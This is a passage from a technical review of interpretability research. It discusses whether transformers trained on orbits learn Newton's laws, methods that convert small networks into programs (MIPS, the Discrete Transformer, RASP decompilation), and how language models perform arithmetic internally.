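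The team used 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones. Some evidence suggests that the probe measures something useful. Among networks trained on the board game Othello, those with better scores also did better when fine-tuned to answer new questions about the board, although this comparison covers at most ten networks.

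### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They first supplied the true force for 1% of the observations of our solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated star-planet pairs and ran PySR on its predictions for other pairs. The search could use the planet's mass m₁, the star's mass m₂ and the distance r. They repeated it on five samples of 1,000 predictions.

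| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles m₁m₂/r². As a control, the team built an "oracle" that looks up the two training examples closest to the true state and predicts the force from them. PySR recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the search could find the law with this amount of data.

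Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas support a weaker claim. One fine-tuned network made all the predictions, so there was only one function to describe, and the five samples were random draws from the same test set. Five unrelated formulas therefore suggest that none of them fits that function well, and the paper doesn't report their errors.

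Planets in the simulations have at most 0.001 times the Sun's mass. With masses measured in solar masses, the second formula equals 0.540 for every planet. In the third, reducing a planet's mass from 0.001 to 0.0009 raises 0.48/m₁ from 480 to 533, so the sine goes through more than eight cycles. Planets of almost equal mass therefore get unrelated forces. The experiment is good evidence that the fine-tuned network did not compute Newton's law, but the formulas reveal very little about what it did compute.

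In an easier version of the test, the team trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, then fine-tuned it on some points of each trajectory and tested it on others. PySR again returned a wrong force law, m₁/e^r, though in this one the force at least falls with distance. The team also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten of its 450 force values, without saying that the values were forces. The models predicted most of the remaining values poorly.

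### Ellipses at long range, forces at short range

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. The 7,000 bins start training with random embedding vectors, which contain no information about which bins are neighbours. They fitted linear probes to the embeddings in the model that Vafa and colleagues had released, and recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. A circular orbit plotted from the probes' outputs appears as four fuzzy clouds of points.

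They call this a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on distance and a network can't calculate distances without a good map. This is probably too strong. They acknowledge that the network might store positions non-linearly, and it could hardly predict positions so accurately if it no longer encoded them. The probe establishes only that the embeddings don't provide a clean map, so later layers would have to build one.

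In smaller experiments on sine waves, the map improved with more data and fewer bins. Its error, 1 − R², was roughly 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15 for V bins and D training tokens, so doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same error. The network can instead be given the coordinates as ordinary numbers. When Liu and colleagues first tried this, small errors accumulated until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the best noise level, this network outperformed the best token-based network at every data size tested.

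They then trained these improved networks on a simpler dataset, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun, and varied the context length, which is the number of past positions the network receives as input. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the geometry of the ellipse: half its length, half its width, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which encodes its orientation and elongation.

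| Context length | R² for ellipse quantities | R² for force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 positions | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

A method based on forces can predict a planet's next position from just the last two. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times Δt². For example, on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is 1, a planet could move from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in the study's time step of 0.2. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) in the next step. Gravity adds (−1, 0) × 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimals. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the whole path and continue along it.

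Liu and colleagues call the long-context network Keplerian and the short-context one Newtonian. The networks differ in degree, since an R² of 0.9 means that much of the other description can also be read from the network. Some overlap is unavoidable because position and velocity determine both the force and the ellipse.

The long-context networks also predicted more accurately over many steps, so choosing the best predictor would have meant choosing a network with a less precise representation of force. For the graph networks, by contrast, accuracy was only a poor guide to readability.

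In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu argues that the transformer of Vafa and colleagues had learned Kepler's laws, and that a Keplerian model is still a model of the world. Several theories can work equally well when the only task is to predict the motion of planets. Training on more varied motion might favour Newton's, since fitting ellipses fails for chaotic systems. This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts only Newton's laws. But the evidence for ellipses comes from Liu's own networks, which received continuous coordinates. Liu and colleagues probed the transformer of Vafa and colleagues only for its map of positions.

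### Differences between the two experiments

The orbit experiments differ in too many ways besides method to support the conclusion that examining a network's internals succeeds where symbolic distillation fails.

Vafa and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the final outputs of a fine-tuned network. In the graph-network experiments, the regression ran on messages inside the trained network. Nobody in the orbit studies has done the equivalent by distilling a layer or attention head of the original transformer. The poor formulas are therefore evidence about the fine-tuned network, and don't rule out a readable formula for some component of the original.

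Liu and colleagues also set an easier problem. Every orbit in their data has the same gravitational strength and time step, so the force depends only on the planet's position. Their Newtonian network doesn't need to represent any mass, whereas the law Vafa and colleagues were looking for includes two masses.

Liu and colleagues found ellipses and forces with probes because they knew what to look for, and they would have missed a network's use of an unfamiliar quantity. They acknowledge this limit and suggest adding a second network or a symbolic regression step that searches the activations for simple relationships and writes out laws such as F = ma without human help. The search inside the network would supply the variables for the regression, which would then find the law relating them, so each method would cover a weakness of the other.

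### Whether fine-tuning erased the force

The strongest reply to Vafa and colleagues is that fine-tuning damaged what they were trying to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and compared several ways of reading the force from it, testing each on 50 sets of out-of-distribution data.

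| Method | Correlation with the true force |
| --- | --- |
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network's activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The first two rows show that the network performs much of the conversion from positions to forces. The last row reproduces the earlier failure. Full fine-tuning mainly changed the later layers, and among the most heavily changed neurons, the best correlation with speed or distance fell by about 0.15. Internò and colleagues call this erasure, though a drop of that size is closer to a partial loss.

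They blame narrow training data, because their reconstruction of the fine-tuning set contains only one star mass. This explanation fits the first force experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which used only our solar system. But it doesn't obviously explain the five strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, where the original networks predicted badly, linear probes on their activations reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with the internal energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task during fine-tuning.

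The two sets of results are compatible, because a network can contain a fairly good estimate of the force and still not rely on it when it learns something new. Vafa and colleagues measured how the network learns, which matters to someone who plans to adapt it, and Internò and colleagues measured what could be read from it before that learning. The estimate they read was inexact, since a correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83. That is below the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found in their Keplerian networks, though Internò and colleagues used a harder test.

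Internò and colleagues also ran PySR on the output of their probe, which brings the formula search closer to the network's internals. They report that it recovered the inverse-square law, but only the most complex of their three listed formulas has an inverse-square term. That formula is 0.1/r² plus an extra sine expression, and the 0.1/r² term includes neither body's mass. The simplest formula, 1/(1/r + 1.16), rises from 0.46 at a distance of 1 to 0.79 at a distance of 10, so gravity would grow stronger as the planet moved away. The team also trained the probe on true forces, so some of the law in its output may come from those labels rather than from the network.

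### Swapping a conserved quantity

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the quantity the probe reads. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether it does for quantities such as energy, which stay constant as a system moves. They used activation patching to replace the activation's value along the direction from which a probe could read the energy with the value from another state. If the network uses that value, its prediction should change with the swapped energy.

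In a network that predicts a pendulum's next state, a probe recovered the energy with an R² of 1.00, but the correlation between the swapped energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. This correlation was also close to zero for a Kepler orbit, for a transformer that received a series of past states, and for Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters.

Liao and Cao also trained a new readout on the same pendulum activations to predict the highest point of the swing. With this readout, the swap had a strong effect, with a correlation of 0.97. They conclude that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. The strong effect is unsurprising, because the highest point depends directly on the energy, so the readout needed information about it. The null result is more informative, though redundant copies of the energy could hide an effect. Liao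 and Cao acknowledge this possibility and report that the null result also held when they swapped 5 or 16 directions at once.

These findings are relevant to the Keplerian networks because a, half the length of an orbit's ellipse, is a conserved quantity that carries the same information as the orbit's energy. In the data of Liu and colleagues, the energy per unit of mass is −1/(2a). Reading a from the network with an R² of 0.998 doesn't show that the network uses it to continue the orbit. It may well do so, since energy is redundant for a network that receives the exact current state but could help one that sees many noisy positions. A swap would test this, but Liu and colleagues report none.

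### Which method a transformer uses for a spring

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, had already combined probes with interventions on a simpler system, the harmonic oscillator. An example is a mass on a frictionless spring. They trained 25 small transformers to predict its next position x and velocity v from earlier ones, and considered three methods that the networks might use:

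- **Linear multistep.** Combine several past states and their rates of change.
- **Taylor expansion.** Start from the current state and add corrections in increasing powers of the time step.
- **Matrix exponential.** Multiply the current state by a two-by-two matrix that gives the exact next state.

If the spring's frequency is ω and θ = ωΔt, the exact next position is x·cos θ + (v/ω)·sin θ, and the next velocity is v·cos θ − ωx·sin θ. The matrix contains the four coefficients in these expressions. A third-order Taylor expansion replaces cos θ with 1 − θ²/2, which is accurate only for short steps. Half a period ahead, the cosine is −1 but the approximation gives −3.93. The training data included time steps of up to a full period, so a network that used the Taylor method would be unlikely to predict accurately.

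Each method requires its own intermediate quantities. The team tested whether a linear probe could read these quantities, whether networks that predicted better also encoded them better, and how much of a layer's activity they explained. Finally, the team replaced a layer's activations with values reconstructed from these quantities alone and counted how many of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the dataset's average.

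| Test (frictionless spring) | Linear multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best R² of a probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Share of activity explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that passed the replacement test | 11 | 11 | 18 |

All three methods would be plausible from the first two rows alone. The counts understate the difference in the replacement test, where errors were about ten times smaller with the matrix exponential. The team also rebuilt the activations of two networks as if the time step had been different, and the predictions followed the altered time step best when the team used the matrix exponential. The other two methods' moderate scores may be by-products of that matrix, because artificial activations made only from it gave them scores close to those in the real networks.

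Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, but do not rule out additional methods. The evidence does not establish that the transformers compute an exponential. For a frictionless spring, three successive positions satisfy xₙ₊₁ = 2cos θ·xₙ − xₙ₋₁, so a network can work out cos θ from past positions without computing one. The experiments show that the entries of the matrix matter to the prediction, but not how the network obtains them or which attention heads and neurons multiply them by the current state. The account is therefore less complete than those of the circuits for modular addition.

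The evidence also weakens when friction is added. The best probe for the matrix exponential reached only 0.54, the share of activity explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16, and the team lists no successful interventions for any of the three methods. The transformers were very small, with one attention head each, and the data contained no noise.

### Laws in internal signals

Some researchers have begun to look for laws in a network's internal signals instead of its outputs. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated orbits without physical labels. Its internal components oscillate at different frequencies, and plotting these against the sizes of the orbits gave a power law with an exponent of −1.4991, close to the −1.5 that Kepler's law of periods implies. This method is close to what Liu and colleagues have in mind, except that the *JEPA-Anything* researchers already knew which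 two quantities to compare and what form the law should take.

Finding the right quantities may be harder in models that learn from video. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that such models spread information about motion over many dimensions, unlike an earlier transformer trained on physics simulations, in which interventions along a few directions had interpretable effects. A quantity spread over many dimensions gives a formula search too many inputs unless someone first finds a way to compress them. In video generators, *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) finds that the layers where physical information is easiest to read are not the ones whose disruption most affects the generated motion. Choosing a layer by how well a probe works could direct the search to the wrong part of the network.

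## Experiments that turn network internals into programs

Searching for formulas inside a network requires choosing which internal quantities to work on, and researchers had to make that choice themselves for the orbit transformers. The choice is easier to automate when a network computes with bits or whole numbers, because its internal states then form separate clusters that a program can label. Several methods use these clusters to turn small networks into computer code.

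### MIPS: from hidden states to Python

MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), is a fully automatic method for recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, as memory. A function f combines the old hidden state with the new item to give the next hidden state, and a function g turns the hidden state into an output. The method has five steps:

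1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found with perfect test accuracy.
2. Simplify the weights. Rotating or stretching the hidden state leaves the output unchanged if the weights change to compensate. MIPS uses this freedom to find coordinates in which many weights are close to whole numbers, then rounds those within 0.01 of one.
3. Label the hidden states. Four clusters can stand for two bits, eight for three bits, and so on. If the states instead lie on a regular grid, MIPS gives each point whole-number coordinates, even if the grid is slanted or has gaps. In one dimension, the states 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they become 1, 2, 4 and 5.
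4. Rewrite f and g as lookup tables for the labelled states. The network is now a finite state machine, meaning a fixed list of states with rules for moving between them.
5. Fit a formula to each table and put the formulas into a Python loop. For bits, MIPS takes the shortest of several logical formulas that are guaranteed to be correct. For whole numbers it tries a linear formula, then every expression of up to six symbols.

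Steps 2 to 4 are a form of circuit analysis, because they look inside the network for the variables it computes with. Step 5 is symbolic regression.

The choice of coordinates in step 2 greatly affects how readable the code is. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the simplified code stores those numbers and adds them. Without simplification, the code starts one variable at 198 and updates it with the line `next_a = -b+c+190`.

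### Binary addition with a carry

One of the networks received two binary numbers, one pair of digits at a time, and had to output the digits of their sum. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, which can be labeled with two bits. There are 24 ways to assign the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 to four clusters, and MIPS chose the one that gave the shortest program. In that program, one bit is the output digit and the other is the carry. If the incoming digits are c and d and the old carry is b, the output is 1 when an odd number of b, c and d are 1, and the new carry is 1 when b + c + d is greater than 1.

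Adding 6 (110 in binary) and 7 (111) from the right-hand digit goes as follows.

| Step | Digit of 6 | Digit of 7 | Old carry | Output | New carry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the outputs are 1101, which is 13. This is the method children learn at school, in base 2.

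Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a tool for checking programs, to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the code, so someone who needs the guarantee can run the code instead of the network. The network's hidden state is continuous and could in principle drift away from the clusters on a very long input.

The code describes the mechanism only down to the level of the hidden state. The function f is itself a small network, and the formula doesn't show which of f's neurons compute the carry.

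### The 30 unsolved tasks

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark. Michaud and colleagues had already removed tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in the other 30 the network had learned the task but MIPS couldn't extract a program. They describe two main causes. In some networks, noise or non-linearity distorted the grid of hidden states, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup table. A person could still guess the rule from such a table, but a search for an exact formula fails. Other networks, such as those that output the most frequent number so far, stored continuous quantities that have no whole-number labels.

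Many of the 32 solved tasks are also similar to one another. Fourteen require only returning an item from a fixed number of steps back, or summing recent or all previous numbers. MIPS solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8.

Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, with example inputs and outputs and three attempts at each. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, including 11 that MIPS missed. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and neither solved the remaining 19. GPT-4 Turbo's count depended partly on luck, since it found the rule for the sum of the last four, five, six or seven numbers but not for the last two or three. These figures are now only of historical interest. The comparison tested whether MIPS could complement a language model, and Michaud and colleagues say that their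 benchmark could never show that MIPS is better than a language model.

### The Discrete Transformer

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the labelling step by designing the Discrete Transformer, which keeps its internal variables separate. In an ordinary transformer, every component adds its result to one shared vector, so features can overlap. In this design, each result is a single number stored separately. An attention head copies one number from the current or an earlier position, and a small sub-network takes two numbers (in the standard setup) and returns one. The choices of which numbers to use begin training as weighted mixtures of all the options and gradually sharpen until only one option remains for each.

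To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues first test whether each attention head looks back a fixed number of steps, or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. This is a simple kind of circuit analysis. They then run PySR on each sub-network and substitute the resulting formulas into one another, starting from the output, until the only variables left are the original inputs.

One task is to report whether the current bit p differs from the previous bit q. With duplicate terms combined, the extracted program is

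m = 3.57(p − 0.41)(q − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56m + 0.17p + 0.17q.

Multiplying this out gives about 0.99p + 0.99q − 2.00pq + 0.01. Allowing for rounding in the printed constants, that is p + q − 2pq, which equals 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ. The formula is correct for the task, but the sub-network received only four pairs of bits, so PySR had four distinct points to fit. Many other formulas pass through the same four points, and the data can't show what the sub-network would do with an input of 0.5.

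The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer reached an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, most of them from the MIPS benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that MIPS solved 21, including binary addition, where the Discrete Transformer's program scored 0.99. Both methods failed on division by 3, motion in a magnetic field, and balanced brackets. The Discrete Transformer also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous values, which MIPS can't handle, including a damped oscillator.

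Zhang and colleagues left out tasks, such as recognising palindromes, whose rules they couldn't write with PySR's standard operators, so the results don't cover those tasks. The design also limits what the network can learn. Since each head copies one value and each sub-network reads two, a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the sequence gets longer.

### Transformer Programs

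The Discrete Transformer adapts an earlier design from *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023). In that design, variables are categories or counts, attention heads follow explicit matching rules, and the remaining layers are lookup tables. Every trained network therefore converts directly into equivalent Python code, without circuit analysis or symbolic regression.

These networks exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven algorithmic tasks with short inputs. They also beat a standard transformer at finding names in news sentences, scoring 76.1 against 70.5. But standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, and in the hardest setting the gap was more than 50 percentage points. Friedman and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the difficulty of training with discrete choices, since they could write correct programs by hand that training failed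 to find.

The extracted programs can be hard to understand. One sorting program was about 300 lines long and relied on a patchwork of rules. For example, one of its heads looks for a 1 when filling early positions and for a 4 when filling later ones. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied programs of more than 2,000 lines that rank symbols by frequency. They could trace individual errors but couldn't work out the overall algorithm. One of these programs came from a network that got 83% of output symbols right but only 16% of complete answers.

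The code was more useful for a simpler task, labeling each symbol with the number of times it occurs. Lee and colleagues' program was right on every test example, but it output six when the input was seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted to seven correctly but had no label for seven, because no symbol had occurred seven times in a training example. After they added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

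The code is also equivalent to the network only once the choices are fully discrete. Partway through training, while its choices were still mixtures, one network for ordinary addition got 90.5% of complete answers right, but the program extracted at that point got 14.2%.

### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) start from small transformers with standard design and training. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, such as selecting positions in a sequence and combining their values. Huang and colleagues prove that a transformer can be rewritten exactly in a version of RASP if its normalisation steps, which rescale activations, can be replaced by linear ones.

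The exact translation is useless to a reader because it has separate variables for the many paths through the network. The translation of a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues therefore use methods from circuit discovery to prune everything that has little effect on the output. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple ones from a small fixed library, which amounts to symbolic regression. The four-layer network's program shrank to three lines, as did the 56-line program of a one-layer network for the same task. Both programs compute each character's share of the string and pick the character with the largest share.

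As in symbolic regression, the result is a Pareto front, here of program length against agreement with the network. Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program that agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs, so a program can count as successful while disagreeing on up to 10%.

Success depended on whether the network had learned a rule that worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on sequences of 51 to 150.

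| | Tasks where a network generalised | Of these, decompiled | Tasks where none generalised | Of these, decompiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks that didn't generalise contain no short program. This is plausible, but a failed search is weak evidence for it, especially since the method also failed on five languages where the network did generalise.

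Huang and colleagues' sorting program is much neater than the one from Friedman and colleagues. At each step it looks for the smallest number larger than the last one it output. The tasks aren't quite the same, since Huang's network outputs its answer one number at a time while Friedman's fills every position at once. Huang and colleagues also kept the networks that generalised best. Still, the result shows that a network can contain a short program without being specially designed to be readable.

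### Extraction after training or readable design

Research has moved towards designing networks to be readable. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that used symbols such as rules or programs to explain or constrain neural networks. Only 79 extracted the symbols from a trained network, while the other 194 built them into the training or architecture.

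If a readable network works well enough to use, its program only has to describe that network. The program may not also explain an ordinary network trained on the same task, and Zhang and colleagues' own experiments count against assuming that it does, because changing their network's design changed the program it learned for the same task. Their network normally found the larger of the last two numbers by arithmetic, as q + relu(p − q). When they removed the sub-networks that do arithmetic, it learned to use an attention head that copies the larger number. For a simulated spring with input xₜ, it normally learned yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When they hid the two most recent outputs, it learned the equivalent rule yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁.

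A program extracted from a readable network is therefore a hypothesis about how an ordinary network solves the same task. It shows that an algorithm can solve the task and that training can find it under certain constraints, but only interventions on the ordinary network can show whether that network uses the same algorithm. This also applies to transformers trained with most of their weights at zero. It applies less to MIPS because its networks have a standard design, but they are the smallest that work, and a larger network might track different states.

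Researchers can test extraction methods on networks whose program is already known. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), converts human-written programs into transformer weights, so researchers can compare an interpretation of the network with the program it was built from. But methods that succeed on these networks may not work on trained ones.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated the weights back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But with networks trained in the usual way on three new games, Astra could read from the weights where objects appear on the board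 but mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a mole.

Part of this difference may be because the models could analyse the Breakout weights with Python, while Astra had no tools for the trained networks. The networks were also very different. An earlier Breakout network that Astra wrote used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and many of its units acted as on/off switches, whereas a trained network for the same game used nearly all of its weights.

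## Arithmetic in language models, by formula and by circuit

Large language models learned to add although nobody designed them to. One team has studied this ability by fitting formulas to a model's answers, and three others by tracing how models reach their answers. The teams used different models and sums, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But every sum has a known correct answer, so it is possible to examine what each account reveals about a model's mistakes.

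### Formulas for a small model's answers

Tan and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, four tasks: adding two three-digit numbers, multiplying two three-digit numbers, counting the 1s in a six-digit binary string, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Each prompt asked for only the numeric answer, but the model's replies, which were limited to 250 tokens, included explanations and step-by-step working, so a short program extracted the final number from each reply. PySR then searched for a formula that turns the numbers in the question into the model's answer.

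The table below lists the selected formulas, where ε is a small constant whose value the paper doesn't give. The addition formula as printed in the paper multiplies the two numbers, which couldn't approximate a sum, so the table adds a plus sign that seems to be missing before the last x₀.

| Task | Correct formula | Selected formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | x₀ + x₁ | x₁·[1/(x₀ − 70.16) + 1.07 − ε(1/(sin x₁ + 0.80) + x₁)] + x₀ |
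| Multiplication | x₀x₁ | x₁·[x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)] |
| Counting | x₀ + x₁ + … + x₅ | (1.67 − 0.11x₀)·[x₁ + x₂ + (x₁(x₀ + 1.43) − 2.50)(x₂ − 0.53)(x₀ + x₃ − 2.15)] |
| Temperature | 1.8x₀ + 32 | 1/[(x₀ − 168.86)(x₀ − 129.65)] + x₀/(x₀ − 51.87) + 33.79 |

For every task except counting, the correct formula was also on the Pareto front, but PySR's selection score ranked a longer one higher. Tan and colleagues take this to mean that the model mostly gets these tasks right but makes some systematic errors. The extra terms could also come from overfitting to chance patterns in the sample.

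The multiplication formula is the easiest to check. It is the correct product plus x₁/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀), which becomes large only when sin x₀ is close to 0.053, making the denominator almost zero. Among three-digit numbers, only 132, 223, 842 and 933 come that close. For these, the extra term changes the product by at least 10%, even allowing for rounding in the printed constants. For the rest, the change is about 1% at most. It is hard to imagine a way of multiplying that fails for 223 but works for 222 and 224. More likely, the sample contained a badly wrong answer to a question with one of these four numbers, and the search used the sine term to fit it. The error might not even have been the model's, since the extraction program could have picked up the wrong figure from the reply.

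This would also explain why the longer formula got a better selection score. If the model is nearly always right, the simple product leaves almost no error except on a few wrong answers. Adding a term that fits one of those answers can then sharply reduce the remaining error, which raises the formula's score.

The addition formula has similar spikes where sin x₁ is near −0.80, but it has a smoother term that could be a real bias. The term x₁/(x₀ − 70.16) adds about 17 to the answer for 100 + 500 and only 0.6 for 900 + 500. New sums with a small first number could test this. Tan and colleagues report no test on new problems for this experiment, and they don't give the model's accuracy.

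The other two formulas are poor descriptions as printed. The temperature formula converts 30 °C to about 32 °F, when the correct answer is 86 °F, so it may contain a misprint. The counting formula does not use the last two digits and gives −4.8 for the string 000000. Symbolic regression was also an odd choice for the counting task, because only 64 six-digit binary strings exist and a list of the model's answers to all of them would have described its behaviour completely.

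The search was also poorly suited to describing typical arithmetic mistakes. It could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines and exponentials, but had no operation that splits a number into digits, so it had no short way to express a rule such as "the tens digit is one too low when the last digits add up to 10 or more".

The experiment can't show which functions a small model is "actually using", although SymTorch's demonstration notebook, *LLM Learned Operations*, presents it as a way to probe this. Each formula covers the whole chain from question to extracted answer, including any working the model wrote out. Even a perfect formula for that chain wouldn't show how the model computed the answer, just as the formula |x| doesn't show which of the two small circuits computed it.

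### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined the internal workings of four language models and concluded that they have no single method for arithmetic. The models were GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The short prompts, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations. Every number was a single token, so the model had to produce its answer in one step with no written working. The team used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

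Activation patching in Llama3-8B showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. There, the MLP layers (the layers of neurons between the attention layers) in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit scored 0.96 for faithfulness when everything outside it was set to its average activation. Faithfulness is a behavioural measure based on the correct answer's logit, scaled so that the full model scores 1 and a model with every component at its average activation scores 0. Within the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score.

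Many of these neurons follow a recognisable rule. One in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond, for example, when the first number is even. Each rule is too weak to determine the answer alone. For 226 − 68, several neurons with unrelated rules each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

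An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule. A match required an overlap of only 60% between the prompts that activate a neuron and those the rule covers. The team had defined the rule types by looking at neurons, and they acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

Ablation provides stronger evidence. Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts covered by that type's rule, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, the team also chose which neurons to remove separately for each prompt. Removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules applied to the prompt reduced accuracy almost to zero, while removing the same number of other important neurons reduced it much less. The rules therefore help predict which neurons a given problem depends on.

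Pythia developed the rules gradually during training, and the team found no sign that they replaced an earlier method, whereas the network for addition modulo 113 had started by memorising.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models do use a familiar algorithm to add. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

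In all three models, the activation for a number is roughly a combination of a straight line and four circles. Position along the line increases with the number, while positions on the four circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. It describes each number with nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle.

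One experiment tested whether GPT-J uses this helix by running the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patching in the right number's activation, rebuilt from the nine helix coordinates alone. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activation. Rebuilding the activation from the nine directions in which activations vary most raised the logit by 6.13, and using a nine-term polynomial raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

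They then traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Patching 20 of the model's 448 attention heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all. Patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers had 95% of the effect of patching all 28.

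One step in this work amounts to symbolic distillation of components. Kantamneni and Tegmark wrote a formula for a neuron's input using linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, then fitted its constants separately for each of the 4,587 most important neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas and set all other neurons to their averages, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real inputs. They chose the formula's form by hand instead of searching for it. But unlike the formulas for Llama's answers, these describe identified parts of the model and passed a causal test.

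Kantamneni and Tegmark identify the algorithm as the Clock, known from modular addition, but the evidence for this is weaker. They expected the model to combine the circles using trigonometric identities, but couldn't isolate that step. Finding a helix for the sum shows what the MLP layers produce but not how they produce it, and the Pizza algorithm also ends with the sum on a circle. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for the sum had a weaker effect, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm.

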